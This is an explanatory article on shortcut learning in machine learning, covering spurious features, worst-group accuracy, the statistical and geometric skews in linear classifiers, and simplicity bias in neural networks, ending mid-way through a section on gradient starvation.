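# Shortcut learning from uneven co-occurrence in training data

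## What a shortcut is and how reliance on one is measured

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model bases its answers on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. The model does well until it meets cases where the two don't occur together. A common example is a program that has to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the program can label most of them correctly by the colour of the ground alone, but it will then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

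Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, extended the example to camels in a thought experiment, in which a network minimises its training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

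### Features, groups and counts

A feature is any property of the input that a model can respond to. The shape of the animal is a *core feature* because it determines the label wherever the task comes up. The background is a *spurious feature* because it goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, such as "green means cow", that works on the training distribution (the mix of cases from which the training examples come) but fails when conditions change, because it does not rely on what defines the task.

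The colour of the ground is also a *low-level feature*, a surface property of the input. In text, low-level features include formats, punctuation marks and single tokens (the words or parts of words that a language model reads and predicts). A question mark is a fair sign of a question, but many low-level features are spurious. In natural language inference, a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that in MultiNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset for this task, the odds of a contradiction are almost three times as high when the word "never" is present (an odds ratio of 2.86).

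Some invented counts for 1,000 training photographs make the same point about the animals.

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | 450 | 50 |
| **Camel** | 20 | 480 |

Grass appears in 90% of the cow photographs and 4% of the camel photographs. This is a *co-occurrence asymmetry*, meaning that a feature appears with one label more often than with another. The 930 photographs in which the background matches the label form the *majority groups*, and the 70 in which it doesn't form the *minority groups*. A rule that uses only the background classifies 93% of the photographs correctly.

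### What training rewards

A model turns an input into an answer using *weights*, numbers that set how strongly, and in which direction, each feature pushes the output. The smallest useful classifier for telling cows from camels has two weights. It gives a photograph a shape score (+1 for cow-shaped, −1 for camel-shaped) and a background score (+1 for grass, −1 for sand), multiplies each score by its weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability that the label is "cow". Large neural networks have billions of weights and build their own features from pixels or tokens.

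The *loss* measures how wrong the model is. Cross-entropy loss, the usual choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. A *gradient step* computes, for each weight, how steeply the average loss over the training examples would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times.

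The classifier comes to rely on the background because training minimizes the average loss, in which each of the 1,000 photographs counts equally. With both weights at zero, the classifier gives every label a probability of 0.5. A small increase in the background weight lowers the loss on 930 photographs and raises it on 70, so the step increases that weight. It increases the shape weight slightly more, because shape is right on all 1,000. But the loss depends only on how well the classifier fits the labels, not on whether it uses the proper feature. Later steps could in principle reverse the increase in the background weight, but *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) proved that linear classifiers can keep relying on the spurious feature even when the core feature alone determines every label.

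If the table held only 500 cows on grass and 500 camels on sand, shape and background would carry the same information. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls this case perfect confounding, where the labels give no basis for preferring the intended feature.

### Two failures that share the name overfitting

The term "shortcut learning" in its present sense comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who brought together failures that different communities had studied as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. In their toy experiment, shape and location were perfectly confounded. They trained a small network on images of stars and moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new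 images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when they broke the link between shape and location, because it had learned location instead of shape. The training images could be classified by shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. They note that a convolutional network, by design, could not have used location. Which rule a network learns therefore depends on its architecture as well as on the data.

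Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules do not fit even the training data. Others fit it but fail on new examples drawn at random from the same source, and Geirhos and colleagues use the word "overfitting" only for these. Shortcuts work on such new examples and fail only after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. The intended solution also works after the shift.

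Other authors use "overfitting" more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, a survey of how researchers talk about spuriousness, observe that people say a model has overfit whenever it relies on correlations that do not hold at test time. Beery and colleagues themselves write of overfitting to backgrounds. This loose usage is unfortunate because memorisation and shortcut learning call for different remedies. A model that has memorised individual photographs cannot recognise a new cow even on grass, whereas a model that has learned "green means cow" handles new cows on grass well. More photographs from the same source help against memorisation but do little about the shortcut, since they contain the same pairing of cows with grass.

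The two can also work together, as Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) showed with a simulation in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Their spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, and they scaled it up so that the model would learn it before the core feature. When the inputs contained only these two features, the model learned the spurious one first and made errors on the minority examples, where that feature disagreed with the label. It then shifted its weight to the core feature and classified both groups correctly. When each input also contained its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorise the minority examples. Its training loss fell to zero, which removed the pressure to learn the core feature, and it failed on new minority examples. Perfect training accuracy, even on minority groups, is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the right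 rule.

### Measuring reliance

Ordinary test error, the share of mistakes on new examples from the same source, can be used to detect memorisation but is nearly useless for detecting shortcuts. On data like the table's, a classifier that uses shape and gets 93% right in every group has the same average accuracy as a rule that uses only the ground.

Accuracy on shifted data is a better measure. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of animal images taken by the same cameras on other days, and 41.04% of images from cameras it had never seen. They then cropped the pictures to the animal, which should have removed most of the scenery. The error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate for new cameras was still more than double the rate for familiar ones. Scenery around the animal therefore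 cannot be the whole explanation; lighting and camera angle also differ between sites. A drop in accuracy on shifted data shows that some rule has stopped working, but doesn't identify the rule.

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst, where each group is a combination of label and spurious feature. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 new photographs in the same proportions as the table. It correctly labels 441 of the 450 cows on grass (98%), 20 of the 50 cows on sand (40%), 456 of the 480 camels on sand (95%) and 6 of the 20 camels on grass (30%). Its average accuracy is 92.3%, but its worst-group accuracy is 30%. On a test set that reverses the pairing, with only cows on sand and camels on grass in equal numbers, its accuracy would be 35%.

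Benchmarks differ in how they weight the average. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights each group's accuracy by its size in the training data, as the example does in effect. A plain mean of the example's four group accuracies would be about 66%, so average accuracies from different papers are not always comparable.

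Gaps of this kind occur in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard networks on three datasets by minimising average loss. One was Waterbirds, which they built by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Each network was at least 99.9% accurate on the training group it classified worst.

| Dataset | Label and spurious feature | Smallest training group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
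|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird; background | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Hair colour; gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Relation of two sentences; negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

A model can score low on one group for reasons other than reliance on the spurious feature. Small groups offer few examples to learn from, and they can differ in other ways, such as having more wrong labels. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) simulated data in which the groups differed only in how the spurious feature was paired with the label. Large models again failed on the minority groups, with a worst-group error of around 55%. When they replaced the spurious feature with uninformative noise, the harm from extra model size disappeared. This is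 good evidence that the spurious feature caused the harm in the simulation, and it makes the same explanation more plausible for the photographs. Worst-group accuracy is also limited in practice because someone must already suspect the feature and label the groups by it.

The most direct measurement changes the spurious feature alone and records what happens to the output. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) turns this into a formal requirement: an arbitrary change to the part of the input that should not matter must leave the prediction as it was. For numerical predictions, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) shows how such reliance adds to error in use. Let $h$ be the model's output, $y$ the true value, and $\bar{h}$ the output averaged over the spurious feature with the core feature held fixed. Then

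$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar{h}-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar{h})^2].$$

The last term is the variation that the spurious feature causes. It is never negative, so removing the reliance cannot make predictions worse. The equation assumes that in deployment the spurious feature is no longer related to $y$ once the core feature is known. If the background still carries information about $y$ that the core feature doesn't, ignoring it makes predictions less accurate.

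To test whether a classifier relies on a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model rewrite sentences to remove it, used a program to check that it was gone, and had a second model confirm that the meaning had survived. They then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten patterns correlated with a label in MultiNLI, the classifier BERT relied on nine and the related RoBERTa on six. The pattern that neither relied on ("always" or "every" in one sentence, "never" or "no" in the other) had an odds ratio of 10.01, far above that of "never" alone. So a strong correlation in the data does not establish that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava concede that an edit cannot hold everything else in a sentence fixed and that co-occurring patterns disappear together, so the measured effect is an upper bound for each pattern.

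Researchers have adapted the idea to systems for which right and wrong labels are not informative enough. An agent that can use tools may run an unnecessary web search because of a cue in the question, ignore the result and still answer correctly. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) therefore compares how often the agent calls the tool with and without the cue. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to mathematics problems and reports the relative fall in accuracy; a fall from 80% to 60% would count as 25%. This measure is less specific, since accuracy may also fall because the longer problem is harder to read.

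Researchers cannot cleanly edit some inputs, such as recordings of people speaking a foreign language. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) diagnoses a shortcut when the machine's marks correlate more strongly with a simple proxy than human examiners' marks do. In written tests, the classic proxy is essay length. The comparison with examiners is needed because good essays may well be longer, and some correlation with length is legitimate.

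### The task decides what is spurious

All these measurements depend on someone having decided that a feature is spurious, and the data cannot settle that. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the bird pictures. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of correlation that a model can turn into a shortcut: those that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) and those that careless data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds.

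Formal definitions have not removed the difficulty. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that this excludes perfect correlations, which can be just as spurious. Their objection seems right, given the stars and moons example.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but few machine-learning researchers use the term that way. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found 12 that relied on a causal definition. Many more judged a correlation by whether it generalises to new data (126 papers), is relevant to the task (104), does social harm (80) or is one that a human would use (53). Some papers were counted more than once. These criteria can conflict. The height of the tide does not cause bright nights, but it predicts them well because the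 moon affects both, so a forecaster might find it useful. Judging a correlation by whether it generalises also requires a choice, because every correlation fails under some imaginable shift and somebody has to decide which shifts count.

Arjovsky and colleagues propose calling a correlation spurious if nobody expects it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Such a correlation can at least leave evidence in data. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pastures and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable cue, whereas cows have the same general appearance in both. This comparison requires keeping the two collections separate, but standard practice is to pool and shuffle them, which removes the information about which collection each photograph came from.

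## Theory of linear classifiers: how unequal counts become weights

In the training photographs, shape separates cows from camels perfectly and the background does not, so it isn't obvious why training should leave any weight on the background. Two older explanations do not fit this case. One applies when the core feature is noisy and the spurious feature supplies information that it lacks, so the most accurate classifier for the training distribution uses both. The other applies when both features predict the label perfectly and the spurious one is simpler. Here the background is no simpler than shape, because each needs only a single weight.

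Nagarajan and colleagues set out to explain failures in tasks of this kind, which they call easy to learn. A task has to meet five conditions:

- The core feature determines every label.
- Its distribution is the same in training and in use.
- Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the core feature (cows on sand look like other cows).
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training.
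- The two features occupy separate coordinates of the input, so a linear classifier can give each its own weight.

Each condition rules out a less basic cause of failure. Without the fourth, many weak spurious features can add up to a strong one. Nagarajan and colleagues showed this by adding a second layer of pixels to images of handwritten digits. Each added pixel agreed with the label only 55% or 60% of the time, but their sum predicted it almost perfectly. After training a network on these images, the researchers reversed the pairing in every added pixel, and its accuracy fell to zero.

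Linear classifiers can rely on the spurious feature even when all five conditions hold, for two reasons. The *statistical skew* is the unequal number of majority and minority examples, which biases the early steps of gradient descent toward the spurious feature. The *geometric skew* is that a classifier using only the core feature needs smaller weights to fit the minority group alone than to fit all the data. Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that in an easy task with neither skew, these classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature.

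### The statistical skew

The smallest example is a classifier with two weights, $w_{core}$ for shape and $w_{sp}$ for the background, both starting at zero. Let the label $y$ be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The core feature equals $y$. The spurious feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, where $p$ is at least one half. The score is the weighted sum of the two features, and a positive score means "cow".

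The loss on each example is $e^{-y \cdot \text{score}}$. This exponential loss behaves much like cross-entropy and makes the algebra exact. Since $y$ times the score is $w_{core}+w_{sp}$ for a majority example and $w_{core}-w_{sp}$ for a minority example, the average loss is

$$L = p\,e^{-(w_{core}+w_{sp})} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_{core}-w_{sp})}.$$

When the steps of gradient descent are very small, the weights follow a pair of differential equations, in which time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by their size:

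$$\frac{dw_{core}}{dt} = p\,e^{-(w_{core}+w_{sp})} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_{core}-w_{sp})},$$

$$\frac{dw_{sp}}{dt} = p\,e^{-(w_{core}+w_{sp})} - (1-p)\,e^{-(w_{core}-w_{sp})}.$$

At the start every exponential equals 1, so the core weight grows at rate 1. The spurious weight grows at rate $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$, the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label minus the share in which it doesn't. If the background matches the label in 93% of the photographs, its weight initially grows 86% as fast as the weight on shape. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives an initial growth rate of the same form in a more general model.

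Adding the two equations, and then subtracting one from the other, separates the majority from the minority:

$$\frac{d(w_{core}+w_{sp})}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-(w_{core}+w_{sp})}, \qquad \frac{d(w_{core}-w_{sp})}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-(w_{core}-w_{sp})}.$$

The first equation means that $e^{w_{core}+w_{sp}}$ grows at the constant rate $2p$, and the second that $e^{w_{core}-w_{sp}}$ grows at the constant rate $2(1-p)$. Both quantities start at 1, so

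$$w_{core}+w_{sp} = \ln(1+2pt), \qquad w_{core}-w_{sp} = \ln(1+2(1-p)t).$$

Half the difference between these two lines is the spurious weight:

$$w_{sp} = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t} \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The spurious weight climbs towards this limit and never comes back down. At the limit, the pull of the many majority examples, whose losses are now small, exactly balances the pull of the few minority examples, whose losses are larger. The core weight keeps growing, but only in proportion to $\ln t$, so the ratio of the two weights falls as $1/\ln t$. For $p = 0.9$ the values are:

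| Time $t$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The ratio would not fall to 0.01 until roughly $t = 10^{48}$. It falls this slowly because an example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its score improves, so the gradients have nearly vanished by the time the early tilt toward the spurious feature is the main thing left to correct. With $p = 0.5$, the two logarithms are equal and the spurious weight stays at zero throughout.

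Reversing the background does not by itself cause errors in this toy model. For a camel on grass, $y$ times the score is $\ln(1+2(1-p)t)$, which is positive from the first step onwards. The classifier would label every photograph correctly even if all the cows in a test set stood on sand and all the camels on grass. It makes errors only if the spurious feature is also stronger than it was in training. If the feature's size grows from 1 to $k$, $y$ times the score for a reversed example becomes $w_{core} - k\,w_{sp}$, which is negative once $k$ exceeds the inverse of the ratio in the table. That threshold rises from about 3.8 at $t = 100$ to 7.9 at $t = 10{,}000$, so longer training makes the classifier safer, but very slowly.

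The result extends beyond two weights. Nagarajan and colleagues considered any easy task in which the core feature is distributed identically in the majority and minority groups, which removes the geometric skew. They compared the part of the score that comes from the spurious feature with the part that comes from the core feature. For large $t$ and up to constant factors, the ratio of the two lies between

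$$\frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Both bounds are zero at $p = 0.5$ and rise with $p$. Earlier theorems had established that convergence could be as slow as $1/\ln t$, but the dependence on the counts is new.

### Copying the majority

Real data usually contain both skews, so a network's failure on them does not show which skew caused it. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the statistical skew by copying examples. They took 30,000 images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and made two versions of each. An extra image channel, either all on or all off, agreed with the label in one version and disagreed in the other. These 60,000 images were the control set. For the experimental set, they copied the agreeing images until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones by ten to one, for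 a total of 330,000 images. Copying an image changes how often it counts in the average loss but adds no new point for the classifier to fit, so the two sets have the same geometry.

A fully connected network trained on the experimental set was more vulnerable to changes in the strength of the extra channel or its pairing with the label. This is good evidence that counts alone can increase reliance on the channel in a non-linear network. Training on the larger set also took more gradient steps for the same number of passes through the data, and in the linear theory the extra steps would have reduced this reliance.

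Nagarajan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a residual network, a common type of deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The spurious feature was a coloured line, and about nine images in ten had the line that matched their class. The result was the same, but the network trained on the control set, which had neither skew, was not fully robust either. They suspect causes specific to how neural networks learn their internal features.

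### The geometric skew

With unlimited training time, the statistical skew would disappear. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on such losses converges in direction to the *max-margin classifier* when a linear classifier can separate the training data. Among the classifiers for which $y$ times the score is at least 1 on every training example, this is the one whose weights have the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of their squares.

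The two-weight toy model requires $w_{core}+w_{sp} \ge 1$ and $w_{core}-w_{sp} \ge 1$. The smallest solution is a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0. This solution does not depend on $p$, because one minority example imposes the same requirement as a thousand. The toy model therefore cannot explain why classifiers trained for a very long time still fail.

The argument so far leaves out that real examples differ in difficulty. Nagarajan and colleagues passed the digit images through 50,000 random non-linear features and fitted max-margin classifiers to training sets of increasing size. The norm grew as they added examples, and the same happened with two classes of CIFAR-10. They don't prove that this must happen, but suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder cases. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives that suspicion some support by proving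 that discarding majority examples lowers worst-group error when the features have long tails, as in a normal distribution, but makes no difference when they are uniformly distributed and so have no tails.

A majority group is a larger sample than a minority group, so it is likely to contain harder cases. Suppose the hardest majority example is an odd-looking cow on grass whose core feature is only 0.2, while no minority example falls below 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 5 to give the odd cow a score of 1. The alternative is to let the background help with the majority and to use just enough core weight to overrule it on the minority. Solving

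$$0.2\,w_{core} + w_{sp} = 1, \qquad w_{core} - w_{sp} = 1$$

gives a core weight of 1.67 and a spurious weight of 0.67, with a norm of 1.80 instead of 5. The max-margin classifier is this second one. Put the odd cow on sand and its score becomes 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier calls it a camel. The same happens to any example with a core feature below 0.4 if its background is reversed. Here a flip alone does cause errors, and more training does not help.

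The general theorem compares two norms. Let $\|w_{all}\|$ be the norm that the core features need to fit all the training data, let $\|w_{min}\|$ be the norm they need to fit the minority group alone, and let $r = \|w_{min}\|/\|w_{all}\|$. In the example $r$ is 0.2. For a spurious feature with values ±1, Theorem 1 of Nagarajan and colleagues states, in its informal version, that the max-margin classifier satisfies

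$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{sp} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

The upper bound has a short proof. On minority examples the spurious feature subtracts $w_{sp}$ from the score, so the core part must contribute at least $1+w_{sp}$, which requires a norm of at least $(1+w_{sp})\|w_{min}\|$. The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm of any classifier that satisfies the margin constraints, so its norm is at most $\|w_{all}\|$. Combining these two inequalities gives the bound.

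The lower bound comes from the opposite comparison. A classifier that uses the spurious feature for the majority and core features for the minority has a norm of at most $\sqrt{1+4\|w_{min}\|^2}$. A classifier with a small $w_{sp}$ must use the core features to reach a margin of at least $1-w_{sp}$ on all examples, which requires a norm of at least $(1-w_{sp})\|w_{all}\|$. If $\|w_{min}\|$ is far below $\|w_{all}\|$, the second classifier has the larger norm, so it cannot be the minimum-norm solution. The full theorem adds small correction terms, and its lower bound holds only if the norm required to fit the minority with core features is less than roughly half the norm required to fit the majority with them.

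These bounds are informative mainly at the extremes. As the minority group shrinks towards zero, $r$ goes to 0 and the spurious weight is at least about 1. When the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, $r$ is 1 and the spurious weight is zero. At $r = 0.2$, however, the bounds allow any weight from 0.11 to 4. Reversing the spurious feature lowers the score of a majority example by $2w_{sp}$, so an example that just met the requirement of 1 becomes an error once $w_{sp}$ exceeds one half. The lower bound guarantees this when $r$ is below 1/16, although the odd cow shows that it can happen at larger $r$.

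Nagarajan and colleagues also showed the effect in health data, where a linear classifier had to separate lower from higher levels of obesity using 20 features such as height and weight. Use of public transport had almost no relation to the label in the original data, and a max-margin classifier trained on them gave it almost no weight and made no test errors. They then drew a biased training set in which public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. Training on this set raised the feature's share of the total weight norm from 0.008 to 0.12. The resulting classifier was 99.5% accurate on test cases where public transport agreed with the label and 57.2% accurate where it disagreed.

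In another of their experiments, a residual network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures tinted blue or green. The tint was independent of the animal, but only about 20 of the 18,000 training pictures were green. When every test picture was green, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. They trace the failure to the difference between the green and blue channels. In a blue picture, this difference is a faint copy of the image, so it helps to identify the animal. In a green picture, the copy has the opposite sign, so the same weights push towards the wrong answer. Counting how often each colour appears with each label would not have revealed this correlation.

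### Why a larger model can do worse on the minority

A model with enough parameters can also fit an example by its accidental details. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that this extra capacity can increase error on minority groups. They trained models with a reweighted loss, in which every group counts equally however few examples it has. On CelebA, the hair-colour task, their narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, but the error rose above 60% in networks wide enough to fit every training example. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features in a linear classifier. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, while models large enough to reach zero training error had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Average error improved with size on both datasets.

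Reweighting stops working in large linear models for the same reason that $p$ dropped out of the max-margin problem. Once the classifier can separate the data, training with any positive group weights eventually leads to the same max-margin classifier, and the norm determines which features that classifier uses.

To study that choice, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a model in which each example has a noisy core feature, a much less noisy spurious feature and many pure noise coordinates. In high dimensions, the noise in one example is almost perpendicular to the noise in any other. A classifier can therefore memorise an example by adding weight along its noise, with almost no effect on the others, but each memorised example increases the classifier's squared norm. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, so its squared norm need only grow with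 their number, whereas one that uses the core feature has to memorise a fixed share of all examples.

In the smallest case the theorem covers, 100 of 200,100 examples belong to the minority. The core feature is noisy enough to point the wrong way for at least 16% of examples, or about 31,700, and a classifier that relied on it would have to memorise them all. A classifier that relied on the spurious feature would have to memorise only the 100 minority examples. By the theorem, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 when there are enough noise coordinates. Without noise coordinates, a reweighted classifier can't memorise examples, and its worst-group error can stay below 1/4 given enough data.

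This setting violates the first condition for an easy task because the core feature is noisy, but the comparison of norms is the same. In simulations with 3,000 examples, Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size hurt performance on the worst group only when the majority was large and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature. When the groups were the same size, large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones.

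The harm from larger models appears in comparison with a small model that reweighting has already helped, so it does not show that larger models are generally worse for minorities. Under ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) examined ordinary training more widely, varying the depth and width of several image and language models. Larger models were never clearly worse on the worst group. Pretrained models improved steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while models trained from scratch stayed about the same. Pretraining may therefore matter more than size, perhaps because it supplies better core features, which the linear models take as given.

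Even in large linear models, the harm is sometimes avoidable. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analysed a loss that multiplies each score by a factor that depends on the example's group. If the minority has a smaller factor, its scores must be larger to meet the same requirement. Unlike reweighting, this changes the max-margin problem. They proved that when the factors are proportional to group size, worst-group error can vanish as the dimension grows, whatever the imbalance. The proof assumes a core signal at least as strong as the spurious one and far more dimensions than examples. Adding a constant to the scores, another popular adjustment, can leave a substantial error however large the model becomes.

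Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that when the spurious signal is sufficiently stronger than the core signal, there are high-dimensional settings in which every method that separates the training data with a margin will, with high probability, do no better than chance under the worst shift. Classifiers that fit the data perfectly and ignore the spurious feature do exist in these settings, but the training data do not contain enough information to identify them. A two-stage method that accepts some training errors achieves low error on the same data. This theorem is compatible with the result of Behnia and colleagues because the two results apply at different relative strengths of the signals.

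### Squared error and weight penalties

The permanent spurious weight in the toy also depends on the loss. Suppose that the classifier minimises half the squared difference between its score and the label. For $p = 0.9$ the spurious weight is then

$$w_{sp}(t) = \tfrac12\left(e^{-0.2t} - e^{-1.8t}\right).$$

It rises to about 0.34 at $t = 1.4$, then falls quickly to about a billionth at $t = 100$. Unequal counts still bias the first steps, but squared error also penalises scores that overshoot the label, so the gradient keeps correcting the weights.

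Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study the general case in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replace the core feature with an unrelated one, for example by swapping a boat for a truck but keeping the blue background, and check whether the output still varies with the original label. Linear regression with plenty of data and no penalty on the weights shows almost no reliance by this measure.

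A penalty on the squared norm restores reliance on the spurious feature, because the penalty is smaller when weight is spread over two correlated features than when it is all on one. In the toy model, a penalty of 0.1 times the squared norm gives a core weight of 0.70 and a spurious weight of 0.20. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, given enough data, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still increases with the penalty. Anyone who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the same source will therefore select some reliance on the spurious feature.

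A network with a very wide, random first layer that stays fixed during training behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even when the training objective doesn't include one. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the non-linear function in the first layer. In one simulation, a strongly curved function produced clear reliance on the shortcut, while a nearly linear one produced almost none.

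### Where the linear account stops

All these models take features such as "shape" and "background" as numerical inputs, so the classifier can weight both from the first step. A neural network that starts from pixels has to construct something like shape before it can use it, and may learn to detect the background much sooner. A linear model cannot represent this delay. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the delay occurs in two-layer networks, where an easier spurious feature slows down the learning of a more complex core feature.

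The theory also cannot predict how much a particular network will rely on a particular background. Comparing the norms requires removing the spurious feature and refitting the data without it. Nagarajan and colleagues could do this because they had added the feature themselves or could delete its column from a table. They point out that in realistic photographs it is often unclear what the spurious feature is, let alone how to remove it.

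## Theory of neural networks: which feature is learned first

In most theories of shortcut learning, a neural network finds the shortcut early and fits most of the training data with it, which then slows or stops the learning of the core feature. The theories differ on what causes the slowdown and whether more training undoes it.

### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. If all cows have positive values on a feature and all camels have negative ones, one piece is enough. In more complex features, the classes alternate in bands. A boundary needs two pieces if camels are in the middle and cows are on both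 sides, and four if there are five bands.

One theorem concerns inputs with a linear feature, a three-band feature and many coordinates of noise, where either feature alone determines the label. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. After training, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, but its weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of at least roughly the square root of the number of coordinates. The three-band weights have barely moved from their random starting values.

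The network learns the linear feature first because cows have high values on it, so the first gradient steps can lower the average loss by increasing its weight. On the three-band feature, cows lie on both the left and the right, so their contributions cancel and the feature's average correlation with the label is zero. Gradient descent can use this feature only through hidden units that already respond more to one side than to the other, and that difference is tiny at the start of training.

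Shah and colleagues tested whether a network relied on a feature by shuffling that feature's values across examples, which breaks its link with the label. For networks trained on one linear feature and 249 banded ones, accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the linear feature and did not change when they shuffled all the others. In their standard synthetic datasets, networks had the capacity to learn the more complex features, and did so with 100% accuracy from the same number of examples once the researchers removed the simplest one. The result also held for images that stacked a handwritten zero on a car or a handwritten one on a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

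In all these datasets the simple feature fits every training example, so the data contain no evidence against it. A harder test paired a linear feature that was right for 95% of examples with seven-band features that were always right. The networks still relied on the linear feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Their training accuracy was 98% to almost 100%, so they had probably memorised many of the examples that the linear feature got wrong.

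Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they can only hypothesize that real shortcuts are simple in this sense. Nobody knows, for example, how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to detect pasture. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that earlier studies relied on semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. Their paper, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gives a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

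### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias explains why a network learns the simple feature first, but not why it then fails to learn the others. The cross-entropy loss is part of the reason. The gradient from each example is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so examples that the network already fits contribute little to further updates.

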